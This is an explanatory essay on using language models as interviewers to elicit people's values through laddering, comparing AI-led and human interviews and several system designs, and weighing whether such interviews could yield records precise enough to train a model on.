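# Language models as interviewers for finding out what people value

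## Asking why until a value appears, and giving the questions to a model

An AI interviewer is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that questions a person by text or voice and bases each follow-up question on the last answer. Social scientists use AI interviewers to learn why people stay out of the stock market, how they think about migration or what gives their lives meaning. An AI interviewer can question hundreds of people, while a human interviewer would manage a few dozen. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people would want, hope such conversations can also produce a record of what people value that is precise enough to train a model on. Both uses depend on asking people why they want what they want, and on stopping at the right point.

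The classic technique is laddering, in which the interviewer starts with a concrete feature of something and repeatedly asks "why is that important to you?", moving from the feature to its consequences and then to a value. According to UXmatters, a magazine for designers, clinical psychologists introduced laddering in the 1960s. AQR's *Laddering*, a glossary entry for practising researchers, traces it to George Kelly's theory that people interpret the world through a set of core personal constructs. Market researchers then adapted it to find out why people buy things. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) sets out the procedure step by step. The interview produces a sequence of features, consequences and values called a means–end chain, because the product's features are the means to the ends the person values.

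### From a bottle to a family

One of Reynolds and Gutman's transcripts concerns wine coolers, a light bottled drink. The interviewer asks which size of bottle the respondent prefers, and the respondent chooses the 12-ounce one. When asked about the benefit of that size, the respondent says there is none and it is just habit. The chain could have ended there, but the interviewer asks why the respondent would not buy a 16-ounce bottle. The respondent says that it is too much to drink, it gets warm, and the rest has to be thrown away. The interviewer asks how that feels, and the respondent says it is maddening because it wastes money. When asked why money is important, the respondent says that they are in charge of the family budget and have to make sure it is spent right.

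Read from the bottom rung to the top, the chain that Reynolds and Gutman recorded runs as follows.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | larger size |
| Consequence | too much to drink |
| Consequence | gets warm |
| Consequence | throw it away |
| Consequence | waste money |
| Value | responsibility to family |

The respondent first answered "habit" and went further only when the interviewer reversed the question, a technique Reynolds and Gutman call negative laddering. They describe other ways to get past a block. The interviewer can ask the respondent to recall the last real occasion, imagine that the product was not available, compare today's habits with those of a few years ago, or explain why friends do the same thing. The interviewer can also say nothing.

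In another transcript, the interviewer draws out a reason by staying silent. A respondent denies that carbonation has any benefit in a wine cooler, then says there is no particular reason for liking it. The interviewer waits, and the respondent, on reflection, says that it makes the drink crisp and refreshing. Two questions later, the chain reaches a sense of accomplishment after mowing the lawn. Reynolds and Gutman treat the answer about carbonation as a reason that the respondent held all along without being conscious of it, but the respondent could equally have made it up because somebody was waiting for one, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

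It is also hard to decide when a chain has reached a value. According to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for laddering interviews with programmers, the interviewer has a value when the why-questions come to an "end", though "goal" is sometimes the better word. This test is weak because people also run out of answers when they are tired or the subject has become too personal. Reynolds and Gutman warn that respondents in that position will say "I don't know", change the subject or find fault with the interview. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a stricter test, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a value is a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that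 is open and one that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour or cherish. By that test "waste money" would fail and "responsibility to family" would probably pass, whether or not the respondent had more to say.

### What the hour costs

Reynolds and Gutman say a laddering interview typically lasts 60 to 75 minutes. It yields two or three chains from about three-quarters of respondents and no more than one from the rest. Yields vary a good deal. Torres, Riba and Freeman (2015), in *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools*, got 84 chains from interviews with consultants, academics and businessmen, but they stopped at ten interviews. The sample of 50 to 60 people that Reynolds and Gutman have in mind would take 50 to 75 hours of interviews. Every interview needs an interviewer who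 has mastered the ways past a block, and coders then have to sort each remark into a category. Aalto University's research methods page *Contextual Laddering* also lists long sessions, the need for a skilled interviewer and difficult analysis as drawbacks. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, report that samples of 20 or fewer are typical in qualitative research generally.

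Small samples limit what researchers can learn from the interviews. Reynolds and Gutman combine everyone's chains into a map, and with 50 to 60 respondents they usually draw a link only if it appears at least three to five times. Often only half of the links that occur come from three or more people. The map therefore leaves out rarer reasons, and comparing subgroups, such as older and younger respondents, soon leaves only a handful of people in each group.

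Using a language model as the interviewer saves the hours a human interviewer would spend, but respondents still have to give their time. Over two weeks in 2023, Chopra and Haaland used one to interview 395 Americans who owned no stocks, and estimated that it reduced cost and time by a factor of ten or more compared with human interviewers. The respondents spent more than 17,700 minutes on the task in total, close to 300 hours, and each received about $12.

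### Interviews, surveys and boxes to type in

Interviews differ in how much the interviewer may decide on the spot. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, usually with the same list of permitted answers, as in a standardized opinion survey. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer follows a topic guide, which Chopra and Haaland describe as three to five broad subjects with an open question for each. The interviewer is also free to probe, which means asking follow-up questions that respond to what the respondent has just said. An open interview has a subject and an opening question, and the rest depends on where the respondent takes it. Laddering doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because the wording of the question hardly changes but the content comes almost entirely from the respondent.

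Structured surveys can miss the different reasons people have for the same policy preference. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) imagine three people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a survey scale, so the survey records the same attitude for each. One has been struggling to find a flat and blames housing shortages. Another speaks warmly of immigrant colleagues and has worked out a private distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third, when the interviewer probes, turns out to be repeating a family norm that she has never thought through.

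Surveys can include an open text field, where respondents answer a question in their own words but get no follow-up. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) compared this format with AI interviews in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. Some of their 2,243 respondents received a fixed request to explain their position on immigration or tariffs, while others spoke with an AI interviewer that asked up to three follow-up questions. Follow-up questions can change a study's conclusion as well as the amount of text it collects. When Chopra and Haaland interviewed people about why they avoided stocks, the most common reason at the start was lack of money, and a text field would have recorded only that first answer. But they had admitted only people who were able to save, and under further questioning many of these people explained that they were afraid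 of losing their savings.

Austin and colleagues point out that a person's opinion after an interview may differ from the one they would give without much thought, and that researchers have no clear way to tell which is the real attitude.

### The loop that AI interviewers share

Most AI interviewers conduct semi-structured interviews, and behind quite different designs they run much the same loop. Chopra and Haaland's version is the plainest.

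The researcher first writes a topic guide. In this study, the guide had four topics (reasons for not owning stocks, perceived barriers, what would happen if the person did invest, and what would have to change), with a budget of two to five questions for each. Every respondent got the same opening question. After each answer, the program gives the model the conversation so far, with older parts summarized, along with the current topic and instructions to ask open questions, stay neutral and follow up anything unclear. The model then writes a question that either probes further or moves on, and the cycle repeats until the guide is used up. In two fixed closing questions, the respondent is asked what the conversation has missed and asked to name the main reason again. The model writes a summary of 200 to 300 words, and the respondent says whether it is accurate.

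Chopra and Haaland describe their interviewer mathematically as a probability distribution over possible next questions, conditional mainly on the conversation so far. Like a human interviewer, it may therefore ask different questions of two people who give identical answers, and a slightly different answer early on can change the rest of the interview.

Designs differ mostly in what determines whether the interviewer probes or moves on. Chopra and Haaland's program counts questions. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) leaves the decision to a single model, which receives the whole conversation at every turn and ends the interview by sending a code to the program. Its sample probes include "Why is this important to you?" *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) runs separate checks on whether the respondent has already answered, has refused, or has had enough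 follow-ups. In *ConvScale* (2026), a planner picks one of three commands at each turn (follow up, next, end). In *SparkMe* (2026), the interviewer model is instructed to weigh depth against coverage but never makes an explicit choice. The choice of model can also affect how much an interviewer probes. When Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 shortly before their study, the interviewer asked too many probing questions and the interviews ran far too long, so they kept the older model.

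### Describing people, or training a model on them

Most of this work aims to describe people for other people to read. Reynolds and Gutman wanted advertisers to know which values a product could appeal to, and Wuttke and colleagues want to know what underlies an opinion about migration.

Klingefjord and colleagues have a different goal, which is to align AI with human values. They divide this work into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an alignment target, and training a model on the target. An alignment target is a data structure that researchers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase. Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, covers the first two stages and leaves the third for later. They also set six requirements for the target. It should be legitimate, meaning that the people a model affects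 recognise and endorse the values in it, and robust, meaning that a resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence. It should be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour, generalizable to situations nobody raised in the interviews, and auditable by humans. It should also be scalable, meaning that adding participants yields wiser values.

An error in the record can do more harm when a model learns from it than when it stays in a study. In the bottle example, the respondent talked about spending a family budget properly, and the researchers wrote "responsibility to family". The looser phrase does little harm to an advertiser, and anyone who doubts it can return to the transcript. But a model that had learned to honour "responsibility to family" might apply it to a user deciding whether to move abroad and leave an ailing parent behind, a question on which the respondent expressed no view.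 The requirement that a target generalize makes this more likely, because generalizing means applying a value to situations nobody asked about. The model would also apply the value to many people who were never interviewed.

A bigger sample also doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction. When six people conduct sixty interviews, their different habits partly cancel out, but one model brings the same habits to all sixty thousand of its interviews. Descriptive research has this problem too, and bad descriptions can contribute to bad policy, so the difference between it and interviewing to train a model is a matter of degree. The difference also partly concerns future work, since Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model.

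Researchers disagree about how to get a record good enough for either purpose. Geiecke and Jaravel give a capable model sound instructions and let it lead the interview. Gårdhus and colleagues prefer to fix the main questions and give the model freedom only between them. In *LadderTeam* (2026), a system for laddering interviews, a second model silently evaluates every probe and response. Klingefjord and colleagues care most that the interview produces the criteria a person applies in a particular kind of choice, in words the person endorses.

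The disagreement is about depth, respondents' experience, fidelity and steering. Depth is how specific an account is and how far it goes into the reasons behind an opinion. A longer interview isn't necessarily deeper, since a model that asks twenty questions may get twenty shallow answers. Respondents' experience matters because the technique is demanding even with a human interviewer. AQR warns that laddering can be very intrusive and stressful, and a model could make this better by not judging respondents or worse by failing to detect their discomfort. Fidelity is how closely the recorded value matches one the respondent holds, including the sense and limits the respondent gave it. The bottle example shows how a three-word label can lose those limits. Steering is any influence that the interviewer's questions, paraphrases or summaries have on what the respondent says or endorses. It can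 occur without leading questions. In preliminary results from Austin and colleagues, people who chose an answer from a list and then explained it to an AI interviewer gave more polarized answers when asked the same question again.

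## The case for letting the model lead the interview

Researchers who let a model run the whole interview hope to combine the detail of an interview with the sample size of a survey. Respondents could name their own reasons, and the sample would still be large enough to compare groups of voters. This works only if the model can interview competently unsupervised and the extra questions bring out something respondents would not have written in a text box.

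### Four models or one

Chopra and Haaland split the interviewer's job among four instances of OpenAI's GPT-4, each with its own written instructions. A "Security Agent" checks whether each answer belongs in an interview, given the question. This guards against people who try to hijack the model or lead it off topic. A refusal to answer counts as a normal reply. If the agent flags a message, the respondent sees a fixed request to rephrase or decline to answer, and the program ends the interview after more than five flags.

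The other three agents do the interviewing. A "Probing Agent" writes the follow-up questions, a "Topic Agent" opens each new subject and a "History Agent" summarizes the conversation. These steps take time, so respondents usually waited two to nine seconds for the next question, with a median of about six. Chopra and Haaland filled the wait with an animation that looks like somebody typing, and they think some delay helps because it gives people a moment to reflect.

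Geiecke and Jaravel think one capable model is enough. They ran their text interviews on GPT-4o, and because a single model writes each question, the next one begins to appear almost at once. The interview depends almost entirely on the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. The prompt assigns the model the role of a professor who specializes in qualitative interviews, outlines the topic, and sets out six rules that they distilled from a handbook by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco.

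The most important rule is to be non-directive, which means letting the respondent raise the subjects. The model must ask open questions and never suggest a possible answer, "not even a broad theme". If someone can't answer, the model should try the question from another angle before moving on, much as Reynolds and Gutman advised for laddering. It should also seek what sociologists call palpable evidence by asking for an example or about the last time something happened, because people who talk in generalities tend to speculate. Under the prompt's heading of cognitive empathy, the model should find out why respondents hold a view, where it came from and whether it fits with the rest of what they have said. It should also welcome different views, ask one question per message and stay on the subject.

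However, a model may not follow the rules in its prompt. Geiecke and Jaravel report that current models have trouble sticking to one question per message. That mistake is easier to detect than a hint at an answer, so a model could more easily break the non-directive rule without anyone noticing.

The design is easy to adapt to new subjects. Geiecke and Jaravel tried it on seven topics, from housing to trust in government, by replacing a single paragraph of the prompt. They then used it for four larger applications, and the one about what gives people's lives meaning is the closest to an interview about values.

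Geiecke and Jaravel also used AI to interview 422 voters a week before the 2024 French legislative election. The voters talked much more about particular policies to fix particular problems than about the general ideology of the party they supported. In the interviews on education and careers, money and family mattered, as earlier research had suggested, but interests and passions mattered most. In the last set of interviews, held shortly after Donald Trump's second term began, Americans described step by step what they expected his new policies to lead to. Geiecke and Jaravel then put these chains of cause and effect into an ordinary closed survey of other people, and the results confirmed that the chains were relevant. This is a modest use of AI interviewing and probably the easiest to defend, because the interviews only have to supply hypotheses, which a conventional survey then tests.

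When researchers use a commercial model, respondents have to agree to let the firm that owns it see their answers, according to Social Science Space's *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (2024). Geiecke and Jaravel's code can also run models on a researcher's own computers, which would avoid this privacy problem, but they did not use such a model for the interviews and grades reported here.

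### What the extra questions bring out

Chopra and Haaland's 395 respondents together answered more than 7,000 questions about why they owned no stocks. They wrote about 40 words per answer, spent around two minutes on each, and put in as much effort at the end as at the beginning. More than 95% finished, although they would have been paid even if they had quit.

The interviews mainly added information about how people's reasons combine. Economists have proposed many separate explanations for why people with savings avoid the stock market, such as the cost of taking part, pessimistic expectations or distrust. Most respondents had several reasons, and some of these went together in ways a theorist might not expect. For example, people who felt they knew too little to invest were also likely to say they couldn't afford it. A single open question could not reveal this pattern. Nor could 20 interviews,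 which might turn up all the reasons but are too few to show which ones go together.

Economists worry about "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker and may have no connection with what people do. In a 2024 revision of the study, Geiecke and Jaravel report that what people said in the interview predicted the choices they made in a survey eight months later. They also found that many people believe investing means picking good stocks and avoiding bad ones, which would take a lot of expertise. Human experts who conducted in-depth interviews reached similar conclusions. These results are good evidence that respondents meant what they said. They are weaker evidence that the follow-up questions helped, since a first answer typed into a box might also have predicted the later choices.

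Geiecke and Jaravel tested the follow-up questions more directly. In August 2024 they recruited 466 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched the sample to the US population on age, income, gender, ethnicity and politics. They randomly assigned people to either an AI interview about what makes their life meaningful or open text fields on the same subject. The interviewer first asked which aspects of the respondent's life made it meaningful and could then ask up to about 30 questions. It went on to ask what the government and the respondent could each do to increase that sense of meaning. People with text fields got three similar questions and were asked to spend about 15 minutes on the main one.

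Respondents wrote an average of 460 words in the interview and 190 in the text fields. Two sociology PhD students from Harvard then compared 20 interview transcripts with 20 text-field responses in pairs, judging which gave a deeper understanding of what the respondent found meaningful. They chose the interview in 75% of the comparisons. They preferred the text-field response only once, and that response was the longest in the sample.

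That exception suggests that the students' judgments depended heavily on length. Geiecke and Jaravel had paired the texts by length rank, the longest interview with the longest text-field response and so on down to the shortest. Since the interviews were more than twice as long on average, the students were usually comparing a long text with a much shorter one. They may well have been right that the interviews revealed more. But the test can't separate the benefit of a well-chosen follow-up from the benefit of asking people to keep going, and answers to a survey that simply repeated "can you say more?" might have been preferred in many of the same comparisons. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which respondents were more satisfied with an AI interviewer than with a list of fixed follow-up questions, but didn't give it richer answers.

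The respondents saw less of a difference than the sociologists did. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who were interviewed gave the interview 3.58 for how well it summarized what gives them a sense of meaning. People who used the text fields gave their own writing 3.45, even though they wrote 190 words and the interviewed group wrote 460.

The interview also affected the people who took it. Afterwards, 52% said they could clearly pinpoint the sources of meaning in their lives, compared with 41% of those who were given text fields. Because participants were randomly assigned, Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that the interview caused the difference, and they consider it an advantage of the interview. But we can't tell from a rise in confidence whether people discovered a reason or made one up, just as we can't tell from the wine-cooler drinker's late answer about carbonation.

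### Dogs, God and belonging

Psychologists have measured meaning in life with questionnaires since the 1960s, and the questionnaires reflect their designers' views of what meaning consists of, usually some mixture of coherence, purpose and mattering. Geiecke and Jaravel wanted to find out what people say when they aren't given categories. They read many of the transcripts, used a language model to look for themes, and listed twelve activities and twelve subjective states. For each of the 211 interviews in the analysis, a model then recorded, with a one-sentence justification, whether the respondent had named each item as a major source of meaning or a state associated with it. To check this coding, they had two research assistants code the interviews too. The correlation between the model's coding and the assistants' was 84% as high as the correlation between the two assistants' coding.

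Family came up in 72% of the interviews, far more than raising children (33%), work (31%) or friends (30%). Pets came up as often as religion and spirituality (17%), which few people designing a multiple-choice survey would have anticipated. Trump voters mentioned religion much more often than Biden voters (28% versus 10%). The most common subjective states were a sense of connection or belonging (79%) and caring for and helping others (57%). Purpose, which is central to the psychologists' questionnaires, came up in 34%.

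These are the sort of results we would expect from interviewing at scale, and neither 20 interviews nor a closed survey would have produced them. But they may not all be values. "Belonging" and "helping others" look like the ends in a means–end chain, and family or work like the means. Geiecke and Jaravel note that someone might feel they are contributing to something greater through their job or through bringing up children. Their percentages count activities and states separately, however, so we know that most people mentioned family and most mentioned belonging, but not how often one led to the other. A laddering study would have recorded that link. The researchers also chose the labels after the interviews. A respondent who talked for ten minutes about driving her sister to hospital appointments might be counted under "helping others" without a chance to say that this was wrong.

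### Would people do it again?

Respondents mostly liked being interviewed by an AI. In Chopra and Haaland's study, 82% rated the interview positively, 74% found the conversation natural, and 53% said they would strictly prefer an AI interviewer to a human one. Geiecke and Jaravel also let people say they didn't mind which they had. Of those interviewed about meaning, 43% would rather have an AI next time, 19% would rather have a human, and 38% didn't mind. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked whether people would have preferred a text box, 76% said no, and one respondent compared the idea to a school essay.

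People who preferred the AI often said they could be honest without feeling judged, and some French voters gave the same reason before the election. Those who preferred a human complained of repetition or speed, and one said the interview "felt like an interrogation".

These figures show that people will accept an AI interviewer, which is much of what a researcher planning a large study needs to know. They show less about whether people prefer one, because respondents compared a conversation they had just had with a human interview they had to imagine. The respondents also do online studies for pay, and people who hate typing to strangers probably don't sign up for those.

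### Grading against an expert who wasn't there

Geiecke and Jaravel also had sociologists judge the interviewer. In the first round, PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics (LSE) who specialize in qualitative interviews read 20 AI-led transcripts, with two students reading each. They graded the interviewer from 1 to 5 against what a human expert could have achieved with the same respondent by text chat. A 1 meant the worst human expert, a 3 the average and a 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95. Of the 40 grades, one was a 1, 13 were a 2, 13 were a 3, 13 were a 4 and none was a 5.

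The students had no human transcripts to read and instead compared each interview with one they imagined an average expert conducting, so this is not a finding that the model performed as well as an average human interviewer. Geiecke and Jaravel chose this method because a comparison with a handful of real interviewers would depend on who those interviewers happened to be. That is a fair concern, but imagined experts vary too. The two grades for the same transcript had a correlation of only 0.41, or 0.62 without one outlier, so the students disagreed a good deal about how well the model had done.

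In June and July 2025, Geiecke and Jaravel added human interviewers. Four PhD students or recent graduates from LSE and Oxford conducted interviews face to face and by text chat, while AI models conducted others by text and by voice. Eight sociology PhD students read the transcripts without being told which kind each one was. They again graded every interview against an imagined expert, rather than ranking the human and AI transcripts against each other. They graded each interview twice, once as if the expert had used text chat and once as if the expert had met the person face to face. The average grades were as follows.

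| Interviewer and format | Grade against an imagined expert using text chat | Grade against an imagined expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could be due to chance. When the students imagined an expert in person, face-to-face human interviews beat typed AI interviews by 0.8, which is about the smallest gap that would be hard to attribute to chance with so few grades. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that AI interviews, especially by voice, are "approaching the performance of human experts". For typed interviews, it seems safer to conclude only that the model did about as well as early-career academics who had to type their questions, and probably less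 well than the same academics in a room with the respondent. *Can AI interview?* (2026) has since compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning 41 people to a typed interview with one or the other.

### Eighty thousand volunteers

The largest study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. Anthropic first tried its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals. The tool is a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to it, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes the project as probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

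The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted the follow-ups to their answers. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or what they value. Between these questions, it asked about the hope behind the vision and what achieving it would make possible, which is close to a laddering question. Many people began with productivity at work and moved on to something else when asked about that hope. A wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks".

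Claude also coded the answers. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to assign each person one main wish and every worry the person expressed. The most common wish was "professional excellence" (18.8%), and "time freedom" made up 11.1%. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%).

Allowing only one wish per person makes the percentages depend on how far each interview went. Someone whose interview stopped at wanting to automate emails would probably count under professional excellence, but might count under time freedom after one more question. Some of the gap between the two categories could therefore come from where the conversations stopped. Using Claude to both conduct the interviews and code the answers adds another risk. If it tends to interpret talk about work as really being about family, that tendency could shape its follow-up questions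 and then its coding of the answers.

The people in the sample had chosen to use Claude and then chose to spend time answering its questions. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had already found AI valuable. Its claim that 67% of people globally view AI positively therefore describes only the users who accepted the invitation, and it would not describe humanity even if eight million of them had accepted. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. People in poorer countries sounded more hopeful, but Anthropic notes that its users are likely to be early adopters keen on new technology, and in a country where few people use Claude they may be a more unusual group than in the United States.

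A sample like this is still good for finding out what kinds of answers exist. Even "creative expression", the least common of the nine main wishes at 5.6%, represents about 4,500 people, enough to show how varied that wish is. The sample can also show which hopes and fears occur together among users. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The order of the questions might have produced some of this link, since the interviewer asked for a vision first and then for developments that would go against it. Anthropic replies that the format should have affected all subjects about equally, but the link between a benefit and the matching harm ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times across the five pairs it examined. The format therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though a question could easily influence people more on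 one subject than on another.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, so they already have some influence on an AI model, through the judgment of employees who read the results. The study doesn't turn anyone's answer into a training objective. That would be hard to do with a category like "time freedom", which leaves out what the person wanted the time for.

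## The case for controlling the chain of whys

When a model conducts an interview from a prompt, it decides when to ask why again and when to move on. Some researchers think this leaves too much to the model and want explicit rules for when to probe, change the subject or end a chain. Without such rules, they worry, two people's chains could end in different places just because the model stopped sooner with one of them.

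### Laddering with a rule-based chatbot

Before large language models, chatbot interviewers had to follow rules. In 2019, Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a chatbot that conducts laddering interviews to find out what ordinary users need from software. Rietz explained in *LadderBot* that the bot first asks which three features of a system someone uses most, then builds a chain for each. Besides asking why, it chooses at random among four techniques borrowed from human interviewers. It asks what problems the feature could cause, asks the person to imagine being without it, asks whether their view has changed over the years, or quotes their last answer and asks for more detail. It quotes the whole answer because it can't identify the important part.

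It also can't detect when a respondent has named a value, so respondents type "stop" when they want to move on to the next feature. This leaves the hardest decision in laddering, when to stop asking why, to the person with the least training in it. Respondents type the same word whether they are bored or have nothing deeper to add.

Rietz planned to test the bot with around 200 students against an established laddering questionnaire. One group would fill in a digital version of the questionnaire, a second would fill it in next to a diagram of their answers so far, and a third would talk to the bot, which displays the same diagram. This design separates the effect of the conversation from that of the diagram.

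*Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis* (Rietz, 2021) reports results from 256 people in Germany, mostly students, who explained why they use features of their smartphones. By then the bot followed a schedule. After its opening why-question, it had a 75% chance of asking another, and if it did, a 25% chance of asking one more. It then asked about problems, absence and the past in random order, following each with either a plain why or a request to clarify, before moving on to the next feature. The bot reacted to a "no" or a bare "yes", but otherwise the content of an answer didn't affect the schedule. Respondents could type "stop" once they had given three answers about a feature, but they did so in only 73 of 255 chains, and the schedule ended the rest.

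The bot got an average of 29 answers from each person, compared with 13 for each version of the questionnaire. The answers were also longer (7.9 words versus about 6), and the interviews took about 17 minutes instead of 8. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022) gives similar figures for the later journal article. But the comparison favours the bot, because the questionnaire had room for only 21 answers, and people could finish after 12 unless they volunteered for extra questions. The bot kept asking until it reached the end of its schedule or was told to stop.

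More answers did not bring proportionally more values. Rietz concluded that the bot produced far fewer chains ending in a value, since its interviews contained 739 links to values and the questionnaires contained 1,423. But only 85 people talked to the bot, while 171 filled in a questionnaire, so the bot's interviews had about 8.7 links per person and the questionnaires about 8.3. Rietz's conclusion may still be right. The totals include indirect links, so a long chain that reaches one value adds more links than a short one. The bot's chains were more than twice as long but produced only about as many links per person, so fewer of them probably ended in a value.

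Many of the extra answers did not move up the chain toward values. About a quarter of the links from features in the bot's interviews led to drawbacks, such as being reachable all the time. When asked to imagine a feature failing or disappearing, people often just named another app they would use. Reynolds and Gutman recommend asking about absence when respondents are stuck, but the bot asked about it even when they weren't.

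### One turn of LadderTeam

A language model can interpret answers, so the rules can depend on what the respondent said. *LadderTeam* describes such a system for collecting feedback on software. A respondent looks at a wireframe, a rough sketch of a screen, and says something vague like "Something feels off". A human facilitator picks out the ambiguous phrase, and the interviewer model offers four possible meanings. The program stores the meaning the respondent chooses as the "confirmed concern" and bases the rest of the interview on it.

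The facilitator also chooses a kind of chain. The one closest to ordinary laddering goes from an attribute to a consequence to a value, although "value" here means a design requirement that a software team could implement. The "five whys" chain is for finding the root cause of a problem, and the "jobs to be done" chain is for finding out what the user is trying to accomplish and what gets in the way.

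Every turn has the same five steps. Suppose a nurse has complained that a table of patients doesn't show the right data, and now adds that she has to open each record to find the patient's weight.

1. **Extract.** A model labels her answer, in this case as a consequence.
2. **State gate.** Ordinary program code checks whether the chain is complete. It needs at least one attribute, one consequence and one value, the consequence has to come before the value, and the chain must be at least three levels deep. The nurse hasn't named a requirement, so the interview continues.
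3. **Judge.** A second model scores the last question and answer, noting whether she avoided the question and whether the interviewer is repeating itself. In the system's active mode, the interviewer has to adopt any change of tactic that the judge suggests.
4. **Generate question.** The interviewer model writes the next probe, perhaps asking what the table would have to show for her to stop opening records.
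5. **User response.** She says it should include height, weight and body mass index. The program adds this to its memory and returns to the first step, where the model can now label the answer as a value and the gate can end the interview.

The conditions in the state gate are meant to prevent an interview from ending too soon. Other guards keep it on topic and stop it from going on forever. If the judge finds that the conversation has left the confirmed concern, for example by moving from the layout of a screen to the way a team works, a "Drift Guard" instructs the interviewer to return to that concern. The judge also flags any tactic the interviewer uses three times in a row. If the answers go in circles or the conversation stalls, the code ends the interview through an "Abort Path".

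### Complete chains with the wrong ending

LadderTeam's developers ran 216 test interviews with two simulated personas, one reluctant and one terse, that replied from a script. They put each persona through three scenarios with four interviewer models and three kinds of chain, and ran every combination three times. The chain converged in 214 interviews (99.1%), meaning that it passed the gate's check for completeness, but only 175 interviews (81.0%) reached the expected final answer.

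The scripts test how good the questions are. If the interviewer asks a generic question, the persona repeats an unhelpful answer. If the interviewer ignores what the persona has just revealed, the persona becomes dismissive again. The persona gives the next line only when a question builds on its words, and the program counts a match when the text it gets is at least 85% similar to the script. The interviews reached the expected endings as follows.

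| Kind of chain | Reluctant persona | Terse persona |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, consequence, value | 34 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Five whys | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Jobs to be done | 33 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

A chain can converge and still end too early because the gate relies on a model's labels. If the model labels a short remark as the root cause, the code finds a complete chain and stops, even if one more good question would have reached the real ending. When GPT-5.5 interviewed the terse persona using the five whys, it averaged only four turns, which gave it a perfect efficiency score, but it missed the expected ending in three of nine interviews. Speed had a similar drawback when the same persona was interviewed about attributes, consequences and values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 turns and found the ending in five of nine interviews, while Gemma, a model small enough to run locally,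 averaged 5.6 turns and found it in all nine.

The wine-cooler drinker first answered that buying the small bottle was just habit, and a model might label a brief explanation like that as a root cause. An explicit rule applies the same test to everyone, but the test here still depends on a model's judgment.

The scripts probably make the interviewer's job easier than it would be with people. The judge found no drift in any of the 216 interviews, which the developers attribute to the wireframes, but the scripted personas also had no other subject to drift to. GPT-5.5 found the expected ending in all nine attribute interviews with the reluctant persona, but it reused tactics in 28% of turns, which might make a real person quit. Each script also had one correct ending, while a real respondent's reasons can't be checked against a known answer. The developers had first tried the system on one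 human and seven simulated respondents. Those interviews all ended naturally with usable chains, but one human is too few to show how often the endings would be right.

### Putting a price on questions

*SparkMe* treats interviewing as an optimization problem. The researcher supplies a topic guide divided into subtopics, and each interview gets a score called its utility:

U = αC − βL + γE

C is coverage of the guide, the sum of scores from 0 to 1 for how fully the respondent has dealt with each subtopic. L is the burden on the respondent, measured here by the number of questions. E is coverage of emergent subtopics, which are relevant matters the respondent brings up that are not in the guide. The researcher chooses the weights α, β and γ according to how much each of these matters.

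SparkMe's developers tested it with a guide of 10 topics and 48 subtopics about how AI is changing people's work. They set α at 1/48, β at 1/72 and γ at 1/24, so an unexpected subtopic added twice as much to the utility as a fully covered listed one. Each question after the tenth lowered the utility by β. Suppose an interview takes 40 questions, fully covers 42 listed subtopics and turns up 3 unexpected ones. Its utility is 42/48 − 30/72 + 3/24, or about 0.583. If one more question fully covers a new listed subtopic, the utility rises to 0.590, and if it turns up an unexpected one, to 0.611. If the question only completes a half-covered listed subtopic, the utility falls to 0.580.

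With these weights, a question about a listed subtopic has a net benefit only if it raises that subtopic's coverage by more than two-thirds. This is a problem for laddering, because the last why may add only a phrase to a subject the respondent has already discussed at length. A researcher could choose other weights, or count a subtopic as covered only once the respondent has reached a value. SparkMe instead has a model check for a situation, a task, an action and a result, a scheme common in job interviews. A respondent can supply all four without saying why the result matters.

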